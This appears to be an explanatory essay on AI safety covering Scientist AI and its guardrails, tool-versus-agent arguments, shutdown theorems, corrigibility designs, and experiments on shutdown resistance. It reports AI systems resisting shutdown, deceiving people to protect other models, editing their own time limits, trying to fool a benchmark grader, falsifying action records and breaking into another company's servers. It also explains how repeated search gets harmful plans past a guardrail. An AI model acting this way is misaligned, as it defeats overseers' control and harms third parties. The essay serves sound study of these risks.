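Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, expect people to try to turn it into an agent. In the simplest case, a user asks it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, has a program carry out the answer, and includes the result in the next question. This gives the combined system a memory, even though Scientist AI starts afresh with each question. The designers warn that users could also create an agent by accident.

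A single question can also be risky if it asks for a plan, because the plans most likely to succeed may resemble those a reward-maximising agent would choose. This is the same worry Wentworth raises about the cancer plans. Scientist AI would have no goal of seeing the plan carried out, but somebody might carry it out anyway.

Contradictory questions cause another problem. A conditional probability is a fraction:

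$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \text{ and } y)}{P(x)}$$

If the question assumes something impossible, the probability of an answer becomes zero divided by zero, and training can't determine it. For example, a user might ask whether a procedure is safe, assuming that its ingredients are both present and absent. Any answer would satisfy the training objective, so a hidden agent inside the system could pick whichever served its purpose. The designers would reject such questions, along with those whose assumptions are extremely unlikely. They would avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by asking what would happen if nobody acted on the answer.

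A theory might also contain a hidden agenda while still explaining the data. Bengio and colleagues expect such theories to get little weight because the agenda makes them longer, and ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less likely before any data is considered. Scheming would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. These are sensible reasons to expect hidden agendas to be rare, but Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

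### Tool AI and Gwern's replies

The idea of an AI that only advises people is older than Scientist AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores them and displays the best. If drivers don't like it, they can change the settings or ignore it, and the program gains nothing by tricking them. On Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both work out which action would best achieve a given goal, but a tool explains the result while an agent takes the action. Programmers can usually separate working out an action from taking it, so he expected that people could run even very advanced AI as a tool.

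One difficulty is that an explanation can itself be an action. Readers discussed this in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, using the example of an AI that is asked to cure a patient and prints a prediction so frightening that the patient dies, which gets rid of the disease. A defender of tool AI answered that this AI was an agent, because a tool would choose its answer separately from how it presented it. He admitted that the more precisely he defined a tool, the less sure he became that most powerful AIs would be tools.

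*Tools want to become agents* points out that even an honestly presented plan may recommend giving the tool more agency. If someone asks a tool for the best way to use their resources, those resources include the tool, and the best plan may be to let it run the project.

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two further reasons to doubt that AI will remain a tool. One is economic. People want results more than advice, and waiting for a person to approve each step is slow. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, approval takes up a larger share of the time, so there is more to gain by removing the person. Suppose an experiment takes 100 hours, of which 20 are spent waiting for approval. Removing the approval would save a fifth of the time. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the experiment takes 28 hours, and removing the approval would cut that to 8, making the laboratory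 three and a half times as fast.

People may also stop contributing much. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people and programs played as teams. At first the people chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, people mainly chose between the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also replies that a system learns more from the same number of observations if it can choose them. Suppose a reaction starts working at one of 1,024 temperatures, and each test shows whether a given temperature is high enough. A chemist who must choose all the tests in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of finding the threshold, but one who can choose each test after seeing the last result needs only ten, by halving the range each time. Gwern concludes that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions.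 An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

This is a good argument for letting a system choose what to learn from. But the useful choices on Gwern's list differ greatly in how much they affect other people. They include which part of an image a network examines, which examples it trains on, how long it thinks and which experiments it runs. Examining a blurred face more closely doesn't interfere with anyone. A few lines of code can choose the ten temperatures, and a chemist can set the oven.

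Scientist AI therefore partly answers the argument about intelligence. It can choose informative experiments and practise on data it generates, while people do the laboratory work. But a system that controls the oven could run thousands of rounds while a chemist runs ten, and some experiments may need adjusting too quickly for a person to keep up.

Scientist AI has no technical answer to the economic argument. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition pushes developers towards more agentic systems, and look to regulation and treaties to restrain developers. They hope that agreement will be easier if people can get most of the benefits of AI without agents. When they made the proposal, developers were already moving towards agents, as Gwern had predicted. In June 2025, TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* described the large sums that OpenAI and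 Google were putting into agents. By late 2026, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio wanted companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable AI.

### What LawZero has published

On 3 June 2025, Bengio announced LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build Scientist AI. It started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version.

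LawZero's main publication so far on the design's safety is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from July 2026. It requires *consequence-invariant* training, which never favours one version of the predictor over another because of what happens after people use it. Real-world results can enter the data for a later version, but only as observations to explain. The paper calls a predictor trained this way "disinterested" because it has no stake in the effects of its answers.

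The central theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, among networks with randomly chosen settings. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share by. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at each level of error, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces one is at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and the paper argues only that $R$ and $C$ should both be small.

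Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them. The paper answers that training measures accuracy, not success at causing harm. A predictor would need to give many false answers that all supported the same harmful plan, and nothing in training pushes it to coordinate them. This is a good argument against such coordination arising by chance. It is weaker if training rewards some feature that happens to produce the coordination, which the paper allows for in $C$.

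The argument also assumes that training starts from a random network. In the short term, Bengio's group planned to adapt existing language models, which have already learned from human writing and from rewards for pleasing people. Such a system might still be useful, but the theorem wouldn't cover it without new evidence about the model it started from.

The theorem also doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, interactions between predictors, or agents that people build around a predictor. It doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes either, such as wrongly calling a chemical procedure safe. The paper sets out requirements for separating claims from facts but doesn't provide a finished method.

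As of late 2026, LawZero doesn't seem to have published test results for a complete Scientist AI, so there still seems to be no measurement of how well it predicts, or of whether its accuracy and safety improve together. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes the safety argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the design at scale.

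The most relevant outside criticism is about AI tools in general. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven. Bengio largely agrees about present methods. The two sides disagree about whether a system trained only to explain data could become effective enough without acquiring the same drive, which will be hard to settle until someone builds such a system.

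### An honest predictor in a goal-seeking program

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, compares the predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. The comparison is apt, but a general can use a weather model to choose the day of an attack. People can likewise use a perfectly honest predictor to pursue a goal by putting it inside a *scaffold*, the ordinary code that sends questions to an AI and acts on the answers.

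Suppose the scaffold has to get a molecule made by Friday. It lists possible steps, uses the predictor to estimate each step's chance of success, and takes the one with the highest chance. If opening a locked cupboard raises the chance from 60% to 90%, the predictor correctly estimates this increase and the scaffold opens the cupboard. Together, the predictor's knowledge and the scaffold's actions and score meet all four conditions for interference, even though the predictor has no goals. A more accurate predictor would identify more interfering steps that raise the chance of success.

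It would also be better at recognising the harm. The scaffold could ask whether the owner would object, and the predictor has no reason to hide the answer. An agent that wanted the cupboard open might lie about it. This is the main safety advantage of the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses it to build a guardrail. The guardrail estimates the odds of a specified harm if the system acts and if it does nothing, and blocks the action when

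$$\log \frac{\text{odds of harm if it acts}}{\text{odds of harm if it does nothing}} > \alpha$$

The designers choose $\alpha$. If they set it to the logarithm of 2, an action may at most double the odds. That could raise a risk from one in a million to two in a million, which may be acceptable. But it could also raise one from 10% to 18%, so a single value of $\alpha$ won't suit every kind of harm. And because small risks add up over many actions, the guardrail has to assess whole projects as well as single steps.

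A scaffold that keeps proposing plans until one passes is also more likely to get a harmful plan past the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail catches 99% of harmful plans and makes its mistakes independently. If the scaffold tries 200 different harmful plans, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through. Repeated search is enough to find the guardrail's mistakes, even if the scaffold has no intent to deceive. Designers could limit the number of attempts or send repeated failures to a person, but both would slow the agent down, so Gwern's economic argument would apply to them.

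Bengio also says the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, as TRT World reported at LawZero's launch. Otherwise the agent may find a harmful plan that the guardrail doesn't understand. This would be expensive, because the developer of a guardrail for the strongest agents would have to keep up with companies that spend far more than LawZero's original $30 million.

A goal-free predictor can therefore remain honest inside a goal-seeking scaffold without making the whole system safe. LawZero's theorem doesn't cover such agents, although LawZero says it is now working on agentic versions. Their safety will depend heavily on the rules people write into the scaffold. For example, if the predictor correctly predicts that the operator is about to stop the work and that locking the door would prevent it, those rules determine whether the scaffold locks the door.

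## An agent that can be switched off

An off switch conflicts with a task even more plainly than an unlocked door does, because an agent can't continue the task once it is off. The catalyst planner jammed its switch for this reason. Researchers have proved theorems about ideal agents and run experiments on language models to find out whether other agents would do the same.

### Three ways to stay on and one way to stop

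*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the best-known theorem. A toy case illustrates it with an agent that can either shut down for good or stay on and choose which of three end states to settle in. Each of the four end states, including being off, gives a fixed reward per step, drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent maximizes only its average reward over an unlimited future, so it goes to the end state with the highest reward.

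Ignoring ties, each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is one of the four, so staying on is best three times in four. If the agent could choose among 999 end states by staying on, staying on would be best 99.9% of the time.

The argument also works without random draws. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, to the four end states, and 18 of them put the 4 on a state where the agent is still on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments where the agent can reach a larger set of end states by staying on than by shutting down. They conclude that an agent of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating it if it physically could.

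The same count applies to any single end state. A robot probably won't find that the exact centre of a room is the best place to stay forever, but it can still pass through the centre on its way to somewhere better. An agent can't leave shutdown, so if it does best by ending up anywhere else, it has to avoid being switched off altogether.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that sees its whole situation and always acts optimally. The figure of three in four also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. Suppose that staying on first takes the agent to a room where it chooses between the three end states. An agent that cares only about its next step compares the reward for the room with the reward for being off. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the chance that the agent prefers to stay on is one in two.

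The result also depends on how the model divides up outcomes. If the agent can leave the laboratory tidy or untidy when it shuts down, and its reward distinguishes between the two, there are five end states. Staying on is then best only three times in five, even though the switch itself is the same.

### Why training isn't a random draw

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. If a developer succeeds in training a model to stop on request, it doesn't matter how many other rewards would have favoured carrying on.

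Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to tie the argument more closely to training, in a result that Thorstad (2026) explains and disputes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They imagine an agent that has learned a reward function which produces the right behaviour in every situation it met in training. The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. If its reward function favours shutdown, a second function can be made by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for another unfamiliar state that the agent can keep returning to. An agent with this second function would have performed just as well in training but, if patient enough, would carry on in the new situation. If training is equally likely to produce either function, at most half of the learned reward functions favour shutdown. The share falls further as the number of states available for swapping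 grows.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that the versions are equally likely. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake probably won't steal it, even if they have never seen one before, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. Thorstad argues that modern AI models also learn general features of situations. A model that declines to steal a garden snake will probably decline to steal an albino one, and it can learn in the same way that it should honour shutdown requests.

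This is a strong objection to the even split, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will stop. If models carry general lessons into new situations, they may also carry over lessons about finishing their work. In that case, what the model learned in training matters far more than the number of possible rewards.

### When power-seeking can be predicted

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much anyone can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He describes the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. At each point, the agent has a set of available *lotteries*, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that its choices could produce. He then generates the agent's goal at random, using a process that favours no outcome in advance.

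On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. He proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the new lotteries extend the old set in every direction, as a large supply of money might, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

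Survival roughly fits this definition. An agent that stays on can do nothing, and Tarsney assumes, with some idealisation, that this has the same result as being off. It can therefore reach any outcome that shutdown would allow, and usually others.

The idealisation is less plausible when the agent has to resist being switched off. If it jams its switch and then does nothing, a technician will still find the switch jammed and have good reason to distrust the agent. The agent can no longer bring about the outcome in which it stopped when asked. Tarsney accepts that most, and perhaps all, real choices close off some possibilities while keeping others open, so one set of lotteries will seldom contain all of another.

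He therefore tries a looser definition, which compares the range of lotteries regardless of which outcomes they favour, but it predicts less. In one example, there are three outcomes, and the third always has a probability of 1/6. Going up gives outcome A a probability of 1/2 and outcome B a probability of 1/3. Going down lets the agent choose between a lottery that gives A 1/3 and B 1/2 and one that gives A 1/6 and B 2/3. An agent that prefers A goes up, and an agent that prefers B goes down. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either, so the extra option below doesn't make it more likely to go down.

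Tarsney concludes that any measure of power that agents tend to pursue, whatever their goals, will leave some pairs of options unranked. In many situations, we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that power is useful. Prediction is easier if the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because with that power it could bring about almost any outcome it wanted. The theory is therefore more informative about an agent that could take over the world than about one deciding whether to jam a laboratory switch.

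The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some intermediate aims are useful for most goals but, as Tarsney reports, doesn't think power is one of them. He also warns that the claim becomes trivial if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, since that is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that his theorems show more than this, because they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. But how much risk it will take depends on its goal, and interfering with an off switch usually means giving something up.

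### What a request to stop changes

A theorem Thornley published in 2024 considers an agent that can leave its off switch alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the switch, only what happens afterwards. He proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and that it will try to cause shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it is off.

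Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to carry on in general but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. If it cares about respecting people's wishes, Thornley's assumption fails, because obeying a request and defying it are no longer equally good.

A request to stop can also be evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 95% chance of being worth 1 and a 5% chance of being a disaster worth −10. The plan's expected value is 0.45, so the agent goes ahead. Its supervisor would ask it to stop in 90% of the disastrous cases and 5% of the others. If she asks, the chance of disaster rises to about 49% and the plan's expected value falls to about −4.4, so the agent has a good reason to stop.

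But the request has this effect only if the agent's score counts the disaster, and the catalyst planner's score counts only information about a catalyst. If a technician announces that she is about to press the switch, the planner's estimate of the risk of being switched off rises from 40% to nearly 100%. Jamming the switch is then worth nearly 0.531 bits instead of 0.212, so the request gives this planner a stronger reason to interfere. Thorstad's argument shows that an agent *can* have a reason to obey, but experiments are needed to find out whether current models do.

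### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published a shutdown study on 13 September 2025, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of mathematics problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. If the model still managed to answer later problems, the researchers counted that as resistance.

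The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Nobody had yet told them to allow it, so they were just finishing what they had been asked to do. When the researchers added an instruction to comply to the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

The researchers next explicitly instructed the model to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its current task. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. When they told it that this instruction took priority over every other, the rate fell to 2%. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes a passage from the study reporting that most models became *more* likely to resist if the instruction was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally put a model's standing rules.

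Thorstad points out that the study used one kind of task, that no model had to cause serious harm to finish it, and that Grok 4 caused most of the interference that remained after models were told to allow shutdown. These are good reasons to doubt that the study shows models would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. But the conjecture also covers small acts of interference, and three capable models interfered with their shutdown in most runs when the prompt didn't tell them to allow it.

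### Unclear instructions or a wish to survive

A Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally suspected that Palisade's earlier reports had a simpler explanation. The models had received two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and nobody had told them which mattered more. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the team's similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version.

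The team counted a model as compliant only if its next action was to ask for the problem that would trigger the shutdown. Saving its answers first counted as a failure.

| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, then a shutdown warning partway through | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, but shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
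| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, also showed no resistance in 500 runs each. The true failure rate is probably below about 0.3% when there are no failures in 1,000 runs, and below about 0.6% when there are none in 500. The team doesn't claim its wording would work everywhere.

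The models' written reasoning supported this explanation. In every run where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance notice, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive, and that the greater danger is an accident caused by unclear instructions.

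While Google DeepMind's team was preparing its write-up, Palisade published its own attempts at clearer wording, which had reduced resistance without removing it. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own test and found that it worked less well than the team's own. The team took this as further evidence that the results depend on how the request is worded. In October 2025, Palisade released updated experiments on Gemini 2.5, Grok 4, o3 and GPT-5. Palisade raised the possibility that models were developing a kind of "survival drive", according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025).

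Google DeepMind's team has the better argument about survival. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted more when it learned that someone would wipe it, and it should still have resisted after finishing its problems. But these results also fit the conjecture well. An agent that has finished its task gains nothing by staying on, so it doesn't meet the four conditions. Gemini usually tried to protect its work in the middle of a task, when it did have something to gain by staying on.

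A reader of the post made much the same point. The reader argued that explicit instructions strongly influence models, so developers can suppress each bad behaviour by forbidding it, but this doesn't show that the model never identified its benefit. A member of the team thought a narrow kind of instrumental convergence was enough to explain the results. In this kind, a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, and the model needn't have a general tendency to preserve itself. The reader replied that he had been worried about the narrow kind all along, because a model that reasoned more would find the same reasoning useful for many other tasks.

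The disagreement matters in practice because, if only the narrow kind exists, developers can solve much of the problem by ranking their instructions clearly. But they still have to foresee the conflict. A prompt that puts shutdown first, for example, contains no instructions for dealing with a locked cupboard.

### Newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown in much more varied settings. They took recordings of AI agents working on 150 programming and computer tasks. At each of ten points in every recording, they inserted a request to stop and asked a model what it would do next. They used six kinds of request, from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process. With seven models, this made 63,000 tests.

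In the earlier experiments, a model that ignored a message may have suspected that an intruder had sent it. The researchers therefore let each model check whether a request carried the digital signature of its trusted operator.

With this check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. Before adding the check, the researchers had run a smaller test with the same requests as plain text. They had also hidden requests to stop in files and search results, where a model *ought* to ignore them. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

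| Model | Didn't stop, could check the request | Didn't stop, couldn't check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

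Without the check, models that rarely disobeyed their operator were often easy for an intruder to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most real requests to stop and most hidden ones, while Qwen ignored every hidden request and nearly half of the real ones. The check made an especially large difference to Anthropic's Fable 5, which failed to stop in 23% of tests without it and in none with it.

Suspicion doesn't explain every failure. In the recordings of real developers, about 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In 12% to 26% of failures, depending on which of the three sets of tasks was used, the model said that the task came first. When told to stop because its token budget was nearly gone, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

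These failures are milder than those in Palisade's tests. Biyani and colleagues count a model as failing if it postpones the shutdown or just keeps working, and neither disables the switch. Some failures may also be slips, since in 18.5% of the failures in the developer recordings, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. The low failure rates for GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6 are encouraging, but the tests are too different to show how much either company has improved since 2025.

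Unfinished work doesn't explain the results of another 2026 study as easily. Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested seven models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in tasks where following an order would shut down a different AI. Duke University (2026) describes a case in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server that held a smaller agent. Gemini did not follow the instruction to delete the files. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers reported that models had deceived people and disabled shutdown to protect other models.

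The shutdown was the assigned task in these tests, so a model pursuing only its task should have carried it out. Neither Google DeepMind's explanation of the mathematics test nor self-preservation accounts for this result. Perhaps the models judged that deleting another agent was wrong, or treated the fictional company as a story in which they were meant to rescue the agent.

### What a designer wants from a switch

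Developers can keep the off switch out of a model's reach, which removes the second of the four conditions and makes the model's attitude to the switch matter less. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output has no effect until a program carries it out, so whether people can halt the system also depends on what that program is allowed to do and who controls its permissions. Keeping the switch out of reach is sensible for every agent, but it gets harder as people give agents wider permissions.

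Some researchers therefore want an agent that would leave the switch alone even if it could reach it. In 2015 Soares and three colleagues called such an agent *corrigible*. They said it should accept or help with attempts to correct it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Three designs show how hard it is to meet all these requirements at once.

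### Indifference to the switch

Stuart Armstrong, one of the 2015 paper's authors, had proposed making an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its switch. The agent gets its ordinary score, $U_N$, if nobody presses the switch. If somebody does, it gets a score for shutting down properly, $U_S$, plus a compensating payment $c$:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the switch}\\ U_S + c & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

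The designers set $c$ so that the agent expects the same total whether or not it is interrupted. For the catalyst planner, an interrupted run is worth nothing, so $c$ is 0.531 bits. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.531 bits however likely an interruption is. Jamming it is worth 0.481 bits after the 0.05-bit penalty, so the planner leaves it alone.

The reward for being switched off has to change with the circumstances. If the apparatus wears out and an uninterrupted run would yield only 0.3 bits, a fixed reward of 0.531 gives the planner a reason to provoke someone into switching it off. The designers can avoid this by recalculating the reward each time from the planner's expectations.

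The strongest objection is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its switch working. Suppose moving a cable would improve the test by 0.01 bits but disconnect the switch. The planner moves the cable, since it loses nothing when the switch stops working. If the switch breaks by accident, the planner won't give up 0.05 bits to repair it. It may also build a helper that has no switch. The design removes the incentive to attack the switch but doesn't meet the requirements to repair safety measures and preserve people's control. A reward for maintaining the switch would help, but then the agent would no longer be indifferent, and it might resist a technician who wanted to replace the switch with a better one.

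### Lives of different length

Thornley's agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so its designers don't need to balance rewards exactly. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, adding a small reward to the long run makes it prefer the long run, but Thornley's agent still has no preference between them.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tried to train agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. Thorstad explains how they measured success. An agent is *neutral* if it chooses evenly between the possible lengths of the game, which they measure by entropy:

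$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

Here $P(l)$ is the probability that the game lasts $l$ steps. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and an agent that always picks the longer one scores 0. An agent counts as *useful* if it collects nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length the game turns out to be. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

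Thorstad objects that a longer run is often better for good reasons. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one, an ordinary agent postpones the end and collects 100. A neutral agent averages 50.5, yet gets a perfect score for usefulness. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long run, although a neutral agent choosing between two lengths always averages at least half of what the better length offers.

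This drawback matters only when the agent has to keep itself running. When people decide how long it runs, it can do its job as well as any other agent. A delivery robot of this kind has no reason to recharge if recharging would take any time away from the deliveries it could make before its battery died. Its designers would have to recharge it themselves or teach it to distinguish a flat battery from an operator's decision to stop it. The trained agents behaved well in grid worlds, but no one has yet shown that a capable agent would keep these preferences when running longer would get it something it has learned to value highly.

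### Control as the only goal

In 2025 Ram Potham and Max Harms proposed the opposite of indifference: an agent whose single overriding goal is to help certain people, its *principals*, guide, correct and control it. Everything else it does serves this goal. If a principal asks for a molecule, the agent makes one because that carries out her wishes, and if she then asks it to stop, it stops for the same reason.

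With this design, instrumental convergence helps the principals. The agent has a reason to stay on only as long as staying on helps them keep control. It should repair a broken switch without being asked, because the fault reduces their control, and put a working switch in any helper it builds. It should also refuse to hide bad news about an experiment, since people can't correct a mistake they don't know about. It would meet the requirements that an indifferent agent fails.

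Because corrigibility is its only goal, Potham and Harms's agent also has no reason to trade it for progress on other goals. An agent that valued both its principals' control and a cure for cancer might give up some of that control for a large enough gain in the chance of a cure.

The strongest objection is that the agent still pursues a goal in the world, and training may give it a slightly wrong idea of what control is. Errors in an indifferent agent's score lead it to neglect the switch, but an agent that promotes control will try to bring about whatever it mistakes for control. For example, if it has learned that its principal is in control whenever she is at her desk in the laboratory, it has a reason to lock her in when she gets up to go home.

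An agent with a correct idea of control could still interfere with other people. An inspector who comes to confiscate the machine threatens the principal's control of it, so the agent may have a reason to keep him out. Potham and Harms propose a programme of experiments for training and testing corrigible models, and the inspector would make a good test case. A nearly corrigible agent should at least help its principal find and correct the agent's mistakes. But the agent that locks her in can listen to everything she tells it about the door and still conclude that she is in control.

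## AI agents that acted outside their assigned task

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose ideas in machine learning, code and run experiments, and write up the results. Sakana's researchers gave each experiment a time limit. When an experiment ran over, the system sometimes edited the code to lengthen the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

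This looks like a small version of the catalyst planner jamming its switch. The limit had stopped the system's run, the system could edit the limit, it needed a finished experiment to carry on, and the edit had no downside for it. But a programmer whose job keeps timing out might well raise the limit too, and language models learn to program from what programmers write. Sakana said this happened in some cases but gave no rate. The episode shows that an experimenting system can remove an obstacle, which hardly anyone disputed, but it gives little idea of how often other systems will.

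Two years later, much more capable agents met a harder obstacle and broke into another company's servers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

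Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* from that August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live site. They gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected group of servers, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

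Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents had carried out the attack. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to faulty tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks searched their surroundings for another way to pass, and found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board.

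Within hours the agents had worked out what the flags were, and METR believes they could have passed just by submitting them. They held back because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how each agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this grader, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and find out how the scoring worked.

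On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face. Early the next day it found a way to extract data from the site, and other agents began leaving their projects to join in. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

### Why the agents attacked

At first it seemed that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and OpenAI's own report in August still described the aim as finding solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. It examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and counted every motive it could detect in their reasoning:

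| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR's analysis found that the agents' *main* motive concerned the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or records in about 30%. These figures are rough because AI agents did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. The classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them.

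The motive matters because stealing an answer is a shortcut through the task, whereas an agent that studies the scorer has started to treat its judge as the obstacle. The agents also ran experiments to study the scorer. Some set traps that would report on it after the agents had finished and could no longer look for themselves. The agent that invented these traps considered a more ambitious one. It guessed that this trap could help only in the 5% of cases where its existing plan would fail, and that the risk of ruining its own result might be over 20%. It weighed gain against loss, as the catalyst planner had, and deleted the trap because the likely loss was greater.

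The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have given little weight to the fact that they were breaking into another company's servers. METR found that they often had no clear idea how the break-in would help them and were broadly hoping to find something interesting. Many thought their permitted method had no chance of working, so even a 2% chance of a useful discovery was an improvement, unless they counted the break-in itself against it.

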